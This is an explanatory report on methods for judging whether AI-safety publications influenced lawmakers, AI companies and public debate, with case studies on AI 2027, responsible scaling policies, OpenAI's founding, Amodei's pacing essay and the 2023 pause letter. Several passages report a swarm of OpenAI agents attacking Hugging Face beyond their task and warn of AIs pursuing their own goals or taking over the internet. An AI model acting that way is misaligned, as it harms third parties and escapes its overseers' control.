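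An evaluator should also check the written record. Witnesses submit written statements, usually much longer than their five minutes of oral testimony. Members also send questions for the record, which witnesses answer in writing. Tokuda, for example, ran out of time and asked for written answers to her question about loss of control. Staff often draft these questions, so one that uses a text's unusual terms can show what the staff have been reading, even if the member has never seen the text.

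### Kokotajlo before the Senate

On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on disaster management led by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat. Testifying gives an author access to lawmakers, but it counts as influence of the text that made the author known only if that text led to the invitation and the testimony changed something.

The oral statement, published in full in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), does not mention *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo introduced himself as a former OpenAI forecaster who had resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and as the head of a small research nonprofit. Any of these could have led the committee to invite him. So could a recent attack by about a thousand AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which he referred to throughout. *AI 2027*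 probably helped, because it had made him one of the best-known forecasters of AI, but a committee looking for a critical former OpenAI employee might have invited him anyway.

Much of the statement follows the scenario's argument. The witness said that Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to automate AI research, and put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He said people would then depend on AI-written explanations to understand what was happening, and would find it harder to notice when AIs were pursuing their own goals. Because the witness was repeating his own argument, these claims count as uptake only when a senator who is under no obligation to agree later adopts them.

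The second of Kokotajlo's two recommendations would be easier to trace than the first. The first was much more transparency about the AI industry. The California report and many others had also recommended that, so a federal transparency bill would be very weak evidence of this hearing's influence. The second was to shift computing power away from automating AI research. Kokotajlo cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10%. Few people had proposed such a ceiling to Congress, so if a bill by Hawley or Kim contained one, the testimony would be an obvious possible source. The evaluator could then check whether either senator had mentioned the idea before 30 September.

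A small calculation shows how quickly the credit shrinks. Suppose that *AI 2027* raised the chance of Kokotajlo's invitation from 20% to 60%, and that hearing him, instead of the next witness on the list, made a law on AI research 2 percentage points more likely. (The numbers are invented.) Through this route the scenario added

(0.60 − 0.20) × 2 = 0.8 percentage points

to the law's chances. The 2 points depend on how replaceable he was as a witness. If another expert would have said much the same, they fall towards zero, however impressive the invitation looks in a report to funders.

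Testifying can still be valuable for the access it gives. A witness may meet staff who ask for help with a bill months later, and a private meeting can have more effect than five minutes of testimony. An evaluator should record the invitation and its date as a trace, but wait until the senators have had time to act before judging whether it influenced them.

### Biases in the record

Officials tend to cite what supports a view they already hold. John Moolenaar, who chaired the House hearing, had already introduced a bill to track advanced chips when he asked Beall how important it was to keep such chips from Chinese companies. Beall cited the smuggling report in his answer and praised the bill. The report appears in the transcript as support for the policy, but it cannot explain why Moolenaar introduced the bill. Krishnamoorthi asked Clark about another bill, which he and Moolenaar were introducing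 that day. Clark called the idea "eminently sensible" but added that Anthropic would want to read the details. To allow for this bias, the evaluator should find out what each official said before the text appeared. If the official already held the same position, the text probably gave them a better argument for it but did not change their view.

The selection of witnesses adds to the problem. In Congress, the majority's staff choose most witnesses, and the minority usually picks one or more. Staff know roughly what each person will say, and they have little reason to invite someone who will embarrass their own member. Moolenaar called for airtight export controls in his opening remarks, and all three witnesses then supported export controls. Such agreement is weak evidence that the witnesses persuaded anyone. An author's invitation from a senator who already agrees with the book is weak evidence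 for the same reason. An invitation from a known opponent would be more informative, particularly if the opponent's questions changed in later hearings.

The largest gap in the public record is what officials read privately. Vance's reading of *AI 2027* came to light in a conversation with a journalist who had just interviewed its author. Other officials may have read it just as closely and never had occasion to say so. Private meetings can also go unrecorded. The hearing transcript shows that Krishnamoorthi and Clark had met before only because Krishnamoorthi mentioned that Clark had told him, at an earlier meeting, about feeding diary entries to Claude.

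Some officials also have a reason not to name their sources. Ashley Hinson, a Republican, asked Clark how Anthropic managed possible conflicts of interest, given its employees' past roles at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and in the Biden administration. A Republican aide who found a good idea in a report from those circles might well use it without citing the report. Official calendars and emails sometimes reveal influence that public statements omit, where the law allows access to them, and officials may say more in confidential interviews than they would at a hearing.

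## Adoption by AI companies

Governments have to keep records of much of what they do, and the law lets outsiders see some of those records. AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to publish, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a text changed a company's behaviour relies largely on documents the company chose to release.

The most obvious evidence of adoption is a credit in the company's policy. A credit is easy to give, and naming a respected outside group can make self-imposed rules look less self-serving, so it is stronger evidence if it specifies what the company borrowed. Shared structure and wording can reveal uncredited borrowing, though two similar policies may both derive from a third document. Comparing dated versions of a policy shows whether the company kept a borrowed commitment once it became burdensome. Employees know about drafts and meetings that outsiders never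 see, but they have reasons to make their employer look good. Lawsuits can force people to release emails they wrote long before anyone expected a trial. But lawyers pick these emails to win a case and may not care where a company's founders got their ideas.

### Responsible scaling policies

The leading AI companies adopted responsible scaling policies, a new kind of policy that the nonprofit METR had described, but the dates complicate the case for crediting METR's proposal with their adoption.

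METR, then called ARC Evals, published its proposal on 26 September 2023. Anthropic had published its first policy a week earlier, on 19 September, according to its *Responsible Capability Scaling*. METR refers to Anthropic's announcement in a footnote, so the proposal cannot have caused the first adoption.

Its authors very probably helped to bring about Anthropic's policy, though. In announcing the policy, Anthropic recognised ARC Evals' "leadership in originating and spearheading" a framework that had inspired its own approach, and thanked the group for its expertise, particularly on testing whether models can act autonomously. In the policy itself, Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of a framework "being developed" by the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals. If the framework was still unfinished, Anthropic must have known it from drafts or conversations.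 The company had some reason to share the credit, but it is hard to see why it would have credited others with originating the idea if that had been untrue.

The structure of the two texts also fits this account, since Anthropic's policy addressed all five headings on METR's list. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels. A model would reach the third level, for example, if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed low-level autonomous capabilities. Anthropic would then need much stronger security, and would not release the model if expert testers found a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. If its models improved faster than its safety measures, it would have to pause training. The company's board had to approve any change to the policy, after consultation with a separate trust.

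Anthropic's ranked levels, however, came from the US government's biosafety standards for handling dangerous pathogens, and METR's proposal has nothing like them. Some of the resemblance may also come from Anthropic's influence on METR, which finished its text after Anthropic had finished the policy and may have learned from the company's drafts. An evaluator measuring only the web page would find that it had no influence on Anthropic's first policy, but METR's whole campaign, including its private advice, probably had considerable influence.

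The proposal could still have influenced the companies that came later. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks. They agreed to set thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

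This spread has several other possible explanations. Governments were pushing the companies in the same direction. Anthropic wrote that its existing safety standards overlapped significantly with commitments it had recently made to the White House, and that the British government had been advocating "responsible capability scaling". The later companies could also have copied Anthropic, which openly hoped to start a "race to the top" among its competitors. METR may have influenced the British position too, in which case its ideas reached the companies through a government. People could also have carried the ideas to the companies. Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the intellectual content of its proposal, had joined OpenAI's board by late 2026.

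Secondary accounts disagree about who originated responsible scaling policies. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), an October 2023 entry on the forum LessWrong, describes them as proposed by ARC Evals (now METR), with a version implemented by Anthropic. Longterm Wiki, a later online reference, credits Anthropic with introducing them and says the other companies followed. An evaluator who relied on Longterm Wiki would miss METR's role, which is a good reason to check the original pages.

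METR's proposal also contains a forecast that an evaluator can check. It called it realistic to hope that, a few months later, more than one developer would have adopted a reasonably strong first policy. The verdict on this and on the wider campaign depends heavily on when somebody asks:

| Date of evaluation | What had happened by then | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| End of September 2023 | Anthropic published a policy, and METR published its proposal a week later | One adopter, through private advice |
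| January 2024 | OpenAI published its framework | METR's forecast has come true, if OpenAI's framework counts as reasonably strong |
| June 2024 | Google DeepMind published its framework, and sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments | The proposal has become an industry norm |
| December 2025 | About 20 companies had published frameworks, many of them vague | Adoption is wide but shallow |
| March 2026 | Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause | The first adopter has abandoned the central commitment |

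Even in the first weeks, people who wanted AI companies to be careful disagreed about responsible scaling policies (RSPs). An Anthropic employee argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that advocates of a pause lacked a coherent policy position, and that good scaling policies were a necessary first step. Another post was titled *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, and its author would have counted every new adopter as a setback.

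The figures for December 2025 come from Longterm Wiki, which rates its own article on the subject 62 out of 100 for quality, so they are only a rough guide. The same article reports that SaferAI, which grades such policies, gave the major ones between 1.9 and 2.2 out of 5 for specificity. METR had expected large benefits from widespread adoption of high-quality policies that included all its key components, and twenty vague policies do not meet that standard.

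The summaries in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) both describe the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which Anthropic linked from its policy page on 24 February 2026, changed this central commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

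People who had counted on Anthropic to stop at a dangerous level of capability would reasonably see this as the end of the policy's most important effect, although METR's proposal never required an unconditional pledge. Its escape clause let a developer keep scaling if it believed its rivals' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Whether version 3.0 abandons METR's design or moves closer to it depends on whether Anthropic accepts these conditions too, especially the requirement to make that admission.

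Anthropic's original pledge was in force for 29 months and could have done some good before the company dropped it. To estimate how much, an evaluator would look for decisions that the pledge changed, such as a delayed release or security spending that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Reports to funders written in June 2024 and March 2026 could honestly reach opposite conclusions, so each should state its date prominently.

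### *Superintelligence* and the founding of OpenAI

The order of events is less of a problem for Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out in July 2014. In August, Musk recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman praised it in a blog post in early 2015 and sent Musk his "Manhattan Project" email in May, and OpenAI was founded in December. The evidence is stronger than in most cases of suspected influence because both men named the book in public before the decision to found OpenAI, when neither had any reason to invent a connection with a company that did not exist yet.

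If the book alarmed two wealthy and well-connected readers into competing with Google, it worsened a problem Bostrom had warned about in it, which was that competition could make each developer less careful. But starting a new laboratory was the founders' own response, not advice they took from the book.

How much difference the book made depends on what its readers would have done without it. Musk was worried about AI before the book came out. In June 2014, he told CNBC that he had invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on a technology that could turn out dangerous, and he mentioned *The Terminator*. Twelve years later, at the trial in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he told the jury that AI "could kill us all" and offered *Terminator* as the bad outcome and *Star Trek* as the good one, Fortune reports. The book may have given him better arguments for his fear, but it is less likely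 to have created it.

Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI is unusually useful because it produced both emails from 2015 and sworn testimony from 2026 about the same events. Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its founding mission as a nonprofit. His case was stronger if the founders had set out to protect humanity, so he had a reason to stress his fear of AI in court. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes how he presented himself as a leading advocate for AI safety. OpenAI replied that he had been happy with a for-profit company as long as he thought he could control it.

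SecurityWeek quotes Musk as saying that he could have made OpenAI a for-profit like his other companies, but "deliberately chose this" for the public good. According to PBS, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked him about emails from before the founding that discussed whether a standard for-profit would be better. The press report *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* describes several documents that contradicted his testimony. OpenAI had its own interest in the dispute, and it accused Musk of suing to help xAI, the competitor he launched in 2023. An evaluator should generally trust a founder's old emails over his testimony when the two disagree.

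Altman's email of May 2015 is therefore better evidence than either man's testimony to the jury. Its argument for developing AI before Google fits Bostrom's book well, since anyone who believes that the first superintelligent machine might decide humanity's future will care a great deal about who builds it. But the argument fits ordinary rivalry with Google just as well, and an ambitious investor who had never read Bostrom could have written much the same email.

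The main objection to blaming the book is that the founders had several other motives. Musk had quarrelled with Larry Page, and by OpenAI's account he also wanted control. Altman wanted to get ahead of Google. Any of these might have been enough reason to start a rival laboratory, but fear of superintelligence, perhaps sharpened by the book, better explains why the founders made it a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity. If Musk was considering a for-profit shortly before the founding, though, the nonprofit form was not settled even then. OpenAI later shifted to a for-profit structure, which Altman defended in court as the only way to raise the money it needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

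*Superintelligence* probably contributed to the founding of OpenAI, but it probably wasn't decisive. Musk and Altman would probably have backed some competitor to Google within a year or two anyway, perhaps with less talk of safety. This is a judgement about what two people were thinking, and better documents could change it. If the book appeared in none of the trial exhibits, that would be only weak evidence against its influence, because the lawyers were arguing about whether the founders had promised to run a charity and had little need to establish who had read Bostrom. A better approach would be to compare what the founders wrote about AI before and after July 2014, and look for ideas that appear only in the later messages.

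### Amodei's essay and embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, although this was not part of their task. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet.

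Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that this included desks, badges and company laptops for the evaluators. The same day, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators access too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", though Anthropic was a major customer of his data centres.

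Few strategy publications have drawn such a quick response from the people they addressed. But it is hard to know how much of this to credit to the essay, because its author ran one of the companies and the summer's incidents had already changed the debate.

Anthropic's own commitment should not count as influence. Amodei was announcing a decision, and there is good evidence that the work was already under way. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company had been building a three-tier system of outside evaluators since the previous year. The Decoder reports that Amodei had already asked, in an earlier essay, for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. At most, the new essay could have made the commitment harder for Anthropic to abandon, since the company would have had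 to go back on it in public.

Altman's promise is more likely to have resulted from the essay. It came within hours, and he is unlikely to have made it that Saturday if Amodei had published nothing. But he was responding to a competitor as well as to the essay's argument. Once Anthropic had promised to let evaluators in, refusing would have made OpenAI look as if it had something to hide. Altman might well have ignored the same essay from a professor, and a two-line press release from Anthropic might have got the same promise.

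OpenAI also had its own reasons to act. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as saying that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers, two of them METR staff, had also spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They published their findings in August, before the essay. Mother Jones also reports that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on a report that came out on 5 November, so they must have started by 20 August, more than three weeks before Amodei called for embedded evaluators.

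The essay introduced a demanding standard, employee-like access, and OpenAI soon began to set its own terms. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that ten days later the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before they were made public. Then Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the agreement on independent auditors that Trump approved at the end of September. From then on, either of two commitments could explain anything the companies did.

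Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions both Amodei's essay and the accord. OpenAI's November announcement referred to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that it did not mention Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he welcomed the programme but suspected that the company was retreating from its stronger commitment. The lack of credit in OpenAI's announcement is poor evidence that the essay had no effect, because OpenAI had little reason to thank a competitor or to remind readers of a promise it had not fully kept.

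By the end of November both companies had let evaluators in, on quite different terms:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 15 October | 16 November |
| Evaluators | Six METR staff with employee-like access | Teams from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Length | Ongoing, according to Amodei's commitment | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
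| Contact with employees | Employees can share information as they would with a colleague, except for categories such as customer data and model architecture | Apollo Research needs to involve OpenAI before substantive talks with employees whom the company has not approved |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in set categories | Apollo Research can describe the limits on its work in public |

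Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six at OpenAI with "scoped rules of access", and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the six-week limit. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. They could also talk only to approved colleagues, so they had much less access than an ordinary employee. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time.

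Anthropic came much closer to what Amodei had promised, but its arrangement had limits too. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR could publish without prior approval, subject only to limited redactions. In the first major report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because the company thought it could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose this, and did so. Outsiders can therefore see how much is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning.

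The report is also relevant to the essay's central demand, that companies improve their models more slowly. METR concluded that progress at Anthropic, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. The assessment covered the month after the essay appeared, so it does not prove that the essay failed. Amodei had written that coordination on the pace of progress could face legal obstacles and need government support, while any company could invite evaluators in by itself. Counting adopted proposals would therefore give the essay a high score for its easiest step.

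OpenAI's later conduct could help separate the essay's influence from the accord's. The accord calls for independent evaluation, and OpenAI's pilot plausibly qualifies. If the company offers nothing further, Altman's promise added little to what he would have agreed to at the White House less than three weeks later. If OpenAI lets its assessors use Slack and talk freely with employees, it will have done something that Amodei asked for and the accord may not require. Even then, the real reason could be another serious incident or California's November lawsuit against OpenAI.

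## Shifts in public debate

Politicians and executives follow the news, so a publication can influence them even if they never read it. It may prompt journalists to ask a new question, or make a demand that once sounded eccentric seem normal. Such influence leaves plenty of evidence, but the evidence is hard to link to one publication, because thousands of people write about AI every week and most of them are reacting to the same events.

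### The audience of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* drew about a million visitors to its website and led to interviews with its authors by the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and many others. According to a fundraising page by the AI Futures Project (2025), the team also ran about 35 tabletop exercises, in which 8 to 14 players spend about four hours in roles such as the American president or the head of the leading AI company. By September 2025, the project had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors.

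Most of these figures measure reach. Two people told the team that the exercise had caused them to shift their career path, which is the closest evidence here of a changed decision. That is a small number for thirty-five exercises with between 280 and 490 places, though other players may have changed course without telling anyone. The donations show that funders liked the work. One small donor, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, explained on the fundraising page that the scenario had made him more aware of specific considerations, such as whether an AI would try to align its successor, though he disagreed with some of its assumptions. His comment is better evidence of conceptual use than general praise, because he named the idea he took from the text.

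Far more people learned about the scenario on YouTube. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, released a video about it in 2025 and published a retrospective that December. The video cost about $160,000, including some 450 hours of staff time. The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views and got 8.9 million. People watched for 1.4 million hours in total, at a cost of 11 cents per hour watched.

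80,000 Hours guesses that an hour of watching its video is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. By that estimate, the 1.4 million hours of viewing are worth between 4,700 and 470,000 hours of reading. Viewers pay less attention than readers and are less likely to be the people the organisation wants to reach, although they are also less likely to have found it some other way. The organisation says it lacks good data on who is watching and whether the video changes their behaviour. When a commenter asked what the team was evaluating for, the team replied that it had not yet settled on a final measure.

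Dividing the credit between the text and the video takes two comparisons. Had nobody written *AI 2027*, 80,000 Hours would probably have made a video about something else. Its second video, "MechaHitler", about Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, cost about $174,000 and got 2.7 million views. By that comparison, the scenario added roughly 6.2 million views. The estimate is rough because the first video had three more months to collect views, while the second started with the 197,000 subscribers the first had brought in. Other film-makers' results also suggest that the subject mattered. A BBC video about the scenario was unusually successful, and the YouTuber Mithuna got 8.1 times her average audience with hers. 80,000 Hours writes that the topic "seems to do well by default".

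The other comparison is with a world that had the text but not the video. *AI 2027* would have kept most of its million website visitors, and some of the people who watched the 80,000 Hours video would have seen the BBC's instead. But 80,000 Hours attributes its video's success partly to the presenter, the cinematic look and an announcement in a newsletter that goes to 500,000 people, none of which the scenario's authors supplied. The shares of views credited to the text and to the video can add up to more than 100%, because many of the views needed both a gripping story and a good film. If the authors and the film-makers each report all 8.9 million views to the same funder, the funder should not add them together.

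### How to test for a shift

Public debate shifts when people who may never have seen a text begin to discuss its subject more often or in different terms. The text's readers will naturally talk about it for a while, so a simple precaution is to count articles on the subject that mention neither the text nor its authors.

The evaluator also needs a measure that one text could plausibly change. *AI 2027* predicted that only 4% of people would name AI in Gallup's 2027 poll on the most important problem, and defended the low number by noting that climate change had just scored 1%. If climate change scores 1% after decades of coverage, one essay is unlikely to have a visible effect on the poll. Counts of news articles, internet searches and uses of a distinctive phrase respond faster.

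Coverage of AI was already growing, so comparing the months before and after publication is not enough to measure a publication's influence. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that the share of Wall Street Journal articles related to AI risk rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a sharp increase after 2022. Almost any text about AI risk from those years will seem to have been followed by a surge of interest.

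An interrupted time series deals with this by estimating the trend before an event and asking how far the later numbers depart from it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give the standard equation, to which an error term is usually added:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX + ε

Y is the outcome, such as the number of articles per week. T is time, and X is 0 before publication and 1 afterwards. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a study of learning losses during school closures, recommends counting T from the interruption, so that it is negative before publication. With this count, β₀ is the number of articles the old trend predicts for the week of publication, β₁ is the weekly growth before publication, β₂ is the jump at publication and β₃ is the change in weekly growth. The error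 term ε covers everything else. The model predicts β₀ + β₁T articles in week T if the text had not been published, so the estimated effect that week is β₂ + β₃T.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that newspapers were publishing 40 articles a week on AI disasters, rising by 2 each week. An open letter appears, and the model gives an immediate jump of 30 articles and a change in growth of −3 a week. The letter's effect is then 30 articles in the first week and zero ten weeks later. It added 165 articles over that period, but by the end coverage was back to the level expected from the earlier trend.

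Lopez Bernal and colleagues illustrate the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. They estimated from 59 months of hospital records that admissions for acute coronary events fell by 11% compared with the earlier trend. The example works well because the ban began on a known day and medical evidence predicted an immediate effect.

Researchers who try several shapes for the effect are likely to find one that fits by chance, so it is safer to choose the expected shape before looking at the data. For an open letter, a temporary jump is a reasonable guess. A book that people read over several years might produce only a gradual change in slope, which is much harder to distinguish from the general growth of interest in AI. Data from neighbouring weeks also tend to be similar (autocorrelation), and ignoring this usually makes estimates look more precise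 than they are.

The most serious problem in attributing a shift in debate to a text is that other events happen at the same time. A comparison topic helps if the other event would have affected it but the text would not. For example, a new chatbot should increase the number of articles about students cheating with chatbots, but a letter about human extinction should not. Suppose cheating articles double from 100 to 200 while articles on AI disasters rise from 20 to 70. Doubling would have brought the disaster articles to 40, so the letter might account for the other 30. It might account for fewer, since a more capable chatbot could frighten people without any letter.

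Counting articles cannot show whether a text changed how people write. Barron, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution*, developed a way to measure this and applied it to 44,913 speeches from the Revolution's first parliament. Software sorted the vocabulary into 100 topics and described each speech by the share it gave to each topic. The researchers then calculated how surprising one speech was to somebody who expected another:

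surprise = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is topic i's share of the speech and qᵢ is its share of the other speech. A speech's novelty is its average surprise compared with the speeches before it. Its transience is its average surprise compared with the same number of speeches after it. Novelty minus transience gives its resonance, which is high if a speech broke with the past and later speakers followed it.

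In an invented case with only two topics, newspapers give 90% of their AI coverage to products and 10% to risks. An essay that then gives the two topics equal space has a novelty of 0.74. If later coverage is 70% products and 30% risks, the essay's transience is 0.13 and its resonance is 0.61. If coverage goes back to 90% and 10%, the resonance is zero, even if many people read the essay.

Barron and colleagues found that Robespierre's speeches combined high novelty with high resonance, which fits his reputation. From about the end of 1790, new proposals from parliamentary committees had unexpectedly low resonance because the parliament was increasingly accepting them with little discussion. A policy proposal that is quietly adopted can therefore look like one that was ignored, so the measure is better suited to texts meant to start an argument than to texts meant to settle one.

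High resonance doesn't prove influence either. If someone writes about AI agents a week before a company releases a popular one, later coverage will resemble the article whether or not any journalist read it.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Two short texts in 2023 were aimed directly at public debate. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter was dated 22 March. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a single sentence that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Goudarzi (2023) reports that more than 350 people signed it, including Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The sentence contained no policy proposal. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety explained that the organisers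 had not wanted to push a menu of 30 interventions.

Both texts received much attention. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of why experts signed the pause letter, calls the public reaction "explosive". It also reports that the institute had personally approached hundreds of leading researchers weeks before publication. Their signatures made the letter famous, although it is unclear how much the signatories agreed with the text. Journalists may have reacted more to the names than to the argument, in which case much of the letter's influence came from the campaign to collect signatures.

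OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, eight days before the date on the letter. The evaluator can extend the equation to two interruptions, with a second jump and a second change in slope, but estimating a slope takes at least two observations, and weekly counts give only about one between GPT-4 and the letter. Daily counts would give eight, but they are noisy and include a weekend. The evaluator would also have to check when the press first reported the letter, which may have been later than the date printed on it. The letter was also partly a reaction to GPT-4 and might have got little attention without it, which would remain a problem even with good data.

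Other warnings appeared in the same months. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) quotes an article by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote that new AI tools threatened "the survival of human civilisation". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky demanded in *Time* that AI development be shut down entirely. Any of these warnings, or using a chatbot, could have made someone worried about AI that spring.

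*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) is the most detailed study of news coverage from this period. It covers 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published on 18 popular English-language news sites in the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, which is a little over sixfold rather than the tenfold increase stated in the abstract. Software labelled the kinds of situation that each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a risk.

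The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became about three times as common relative to other labels. Two people also read 400 sentences that mentioned danger. About a third of those written before ChatGPT presented AI as the source, compared with about two thirds of those written afterwards. Many of the new sentences were about specific abuses such as fraud. The share about vague or very broad threats roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

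This looks like the change the pause letter was meant to bring about, but the study can't show that the letter caused it. Ryazanov and colleagues divided their articles at the launch of ChatGPT, so nearly four months of the later period came before the letter. They also make no causal claim about ChatGPT. Dividing the same data in late March instead would be a fairer test of the letter's influence. The data end on 31 May 2023, a day after the extinction statement, so they can show almost nothing about that statement's influence.

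Evidence from Sweden suggests that the change began earlier and mostly concerned other risks. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of opinion articles in the Swedish press, found that their number increased significantly from January 2023, two months before the pause letter. Articles on short-term risks increased the most and those on long-term risks more modestly, while a majority contained no core argument about risk. One article accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity. If the letter had turned the Swedish debate towards extinction, there should have been more articles like this one, though the letter also raised short-term worries such as propaganda and lost jobs.

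*Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that virtually all critics of the two texts thought they failed to address the harms AI was already doing. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". But talk of extinction does not seem to have crowded out present harms. In Sweden, articles about those harms increased more than any other kind of article about risk, and on English-language sites fraud and abuse drove much of the new alarm. Coverage of present harms might have grown even faster without the letters, but there is no sign of this in the available counts.

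Commentators disagreed about how the press had treated the warnings. CNN (2023) complained that news organisations had handled the extinction statement as "just another headline". Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes a media flooded with doomsday scenarios, and cites Time's June 2023 cover, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY". It adds that strict AI bills soon followed, but the order of events is weak evidence that the coverage caused them. Both writers could be right about the examples they chose, which is a good reason to count articles rather than rely on examples.

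An evaluator could try to trace the comparisons made in the extinction statement. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons or climate change were a common theme in a study of three newspapers. But Musk had compared AI with nuclear weapons in 2014, so that comparison can't be used as a marker of the statement's influence. Listing AI together with both pandemics and nuclear war is more distinctive, so the evaluator could check whether journalists and politicians kept doing so months later without quoting the statement.

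Opinion surveys show some movement too. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of such risks, asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. About 6.9% mentioned AI in December 2022, and about 12.3% in April 2023. The organisation reports this as growth of 178%, but the correct figure is 78%. The second survey had 350 participants. If the first had about as many, the increase of 5.4 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The organisation attributed the rise to coverage of ChatGPT, which at least 80% of the April participants had heard of. Both the pause letter and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys.

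The April participants also read or watched one news item each and then answered the same questions again. Some of the items spread the letter's demand, such as a CNBC interview titled "Here's why A.I. needs a six-month pause". After that interview, and also after a CNN interview about pausing AI experiments, 48% of participants gave AI more prominence among possible causes of extinction. With about 50 people per item, no control group and only a short time between the two sets of answers, these figures cannot show that anybody's opinion changed for long. People may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. (Randomized tests of persuasion avoid some of these problems.)

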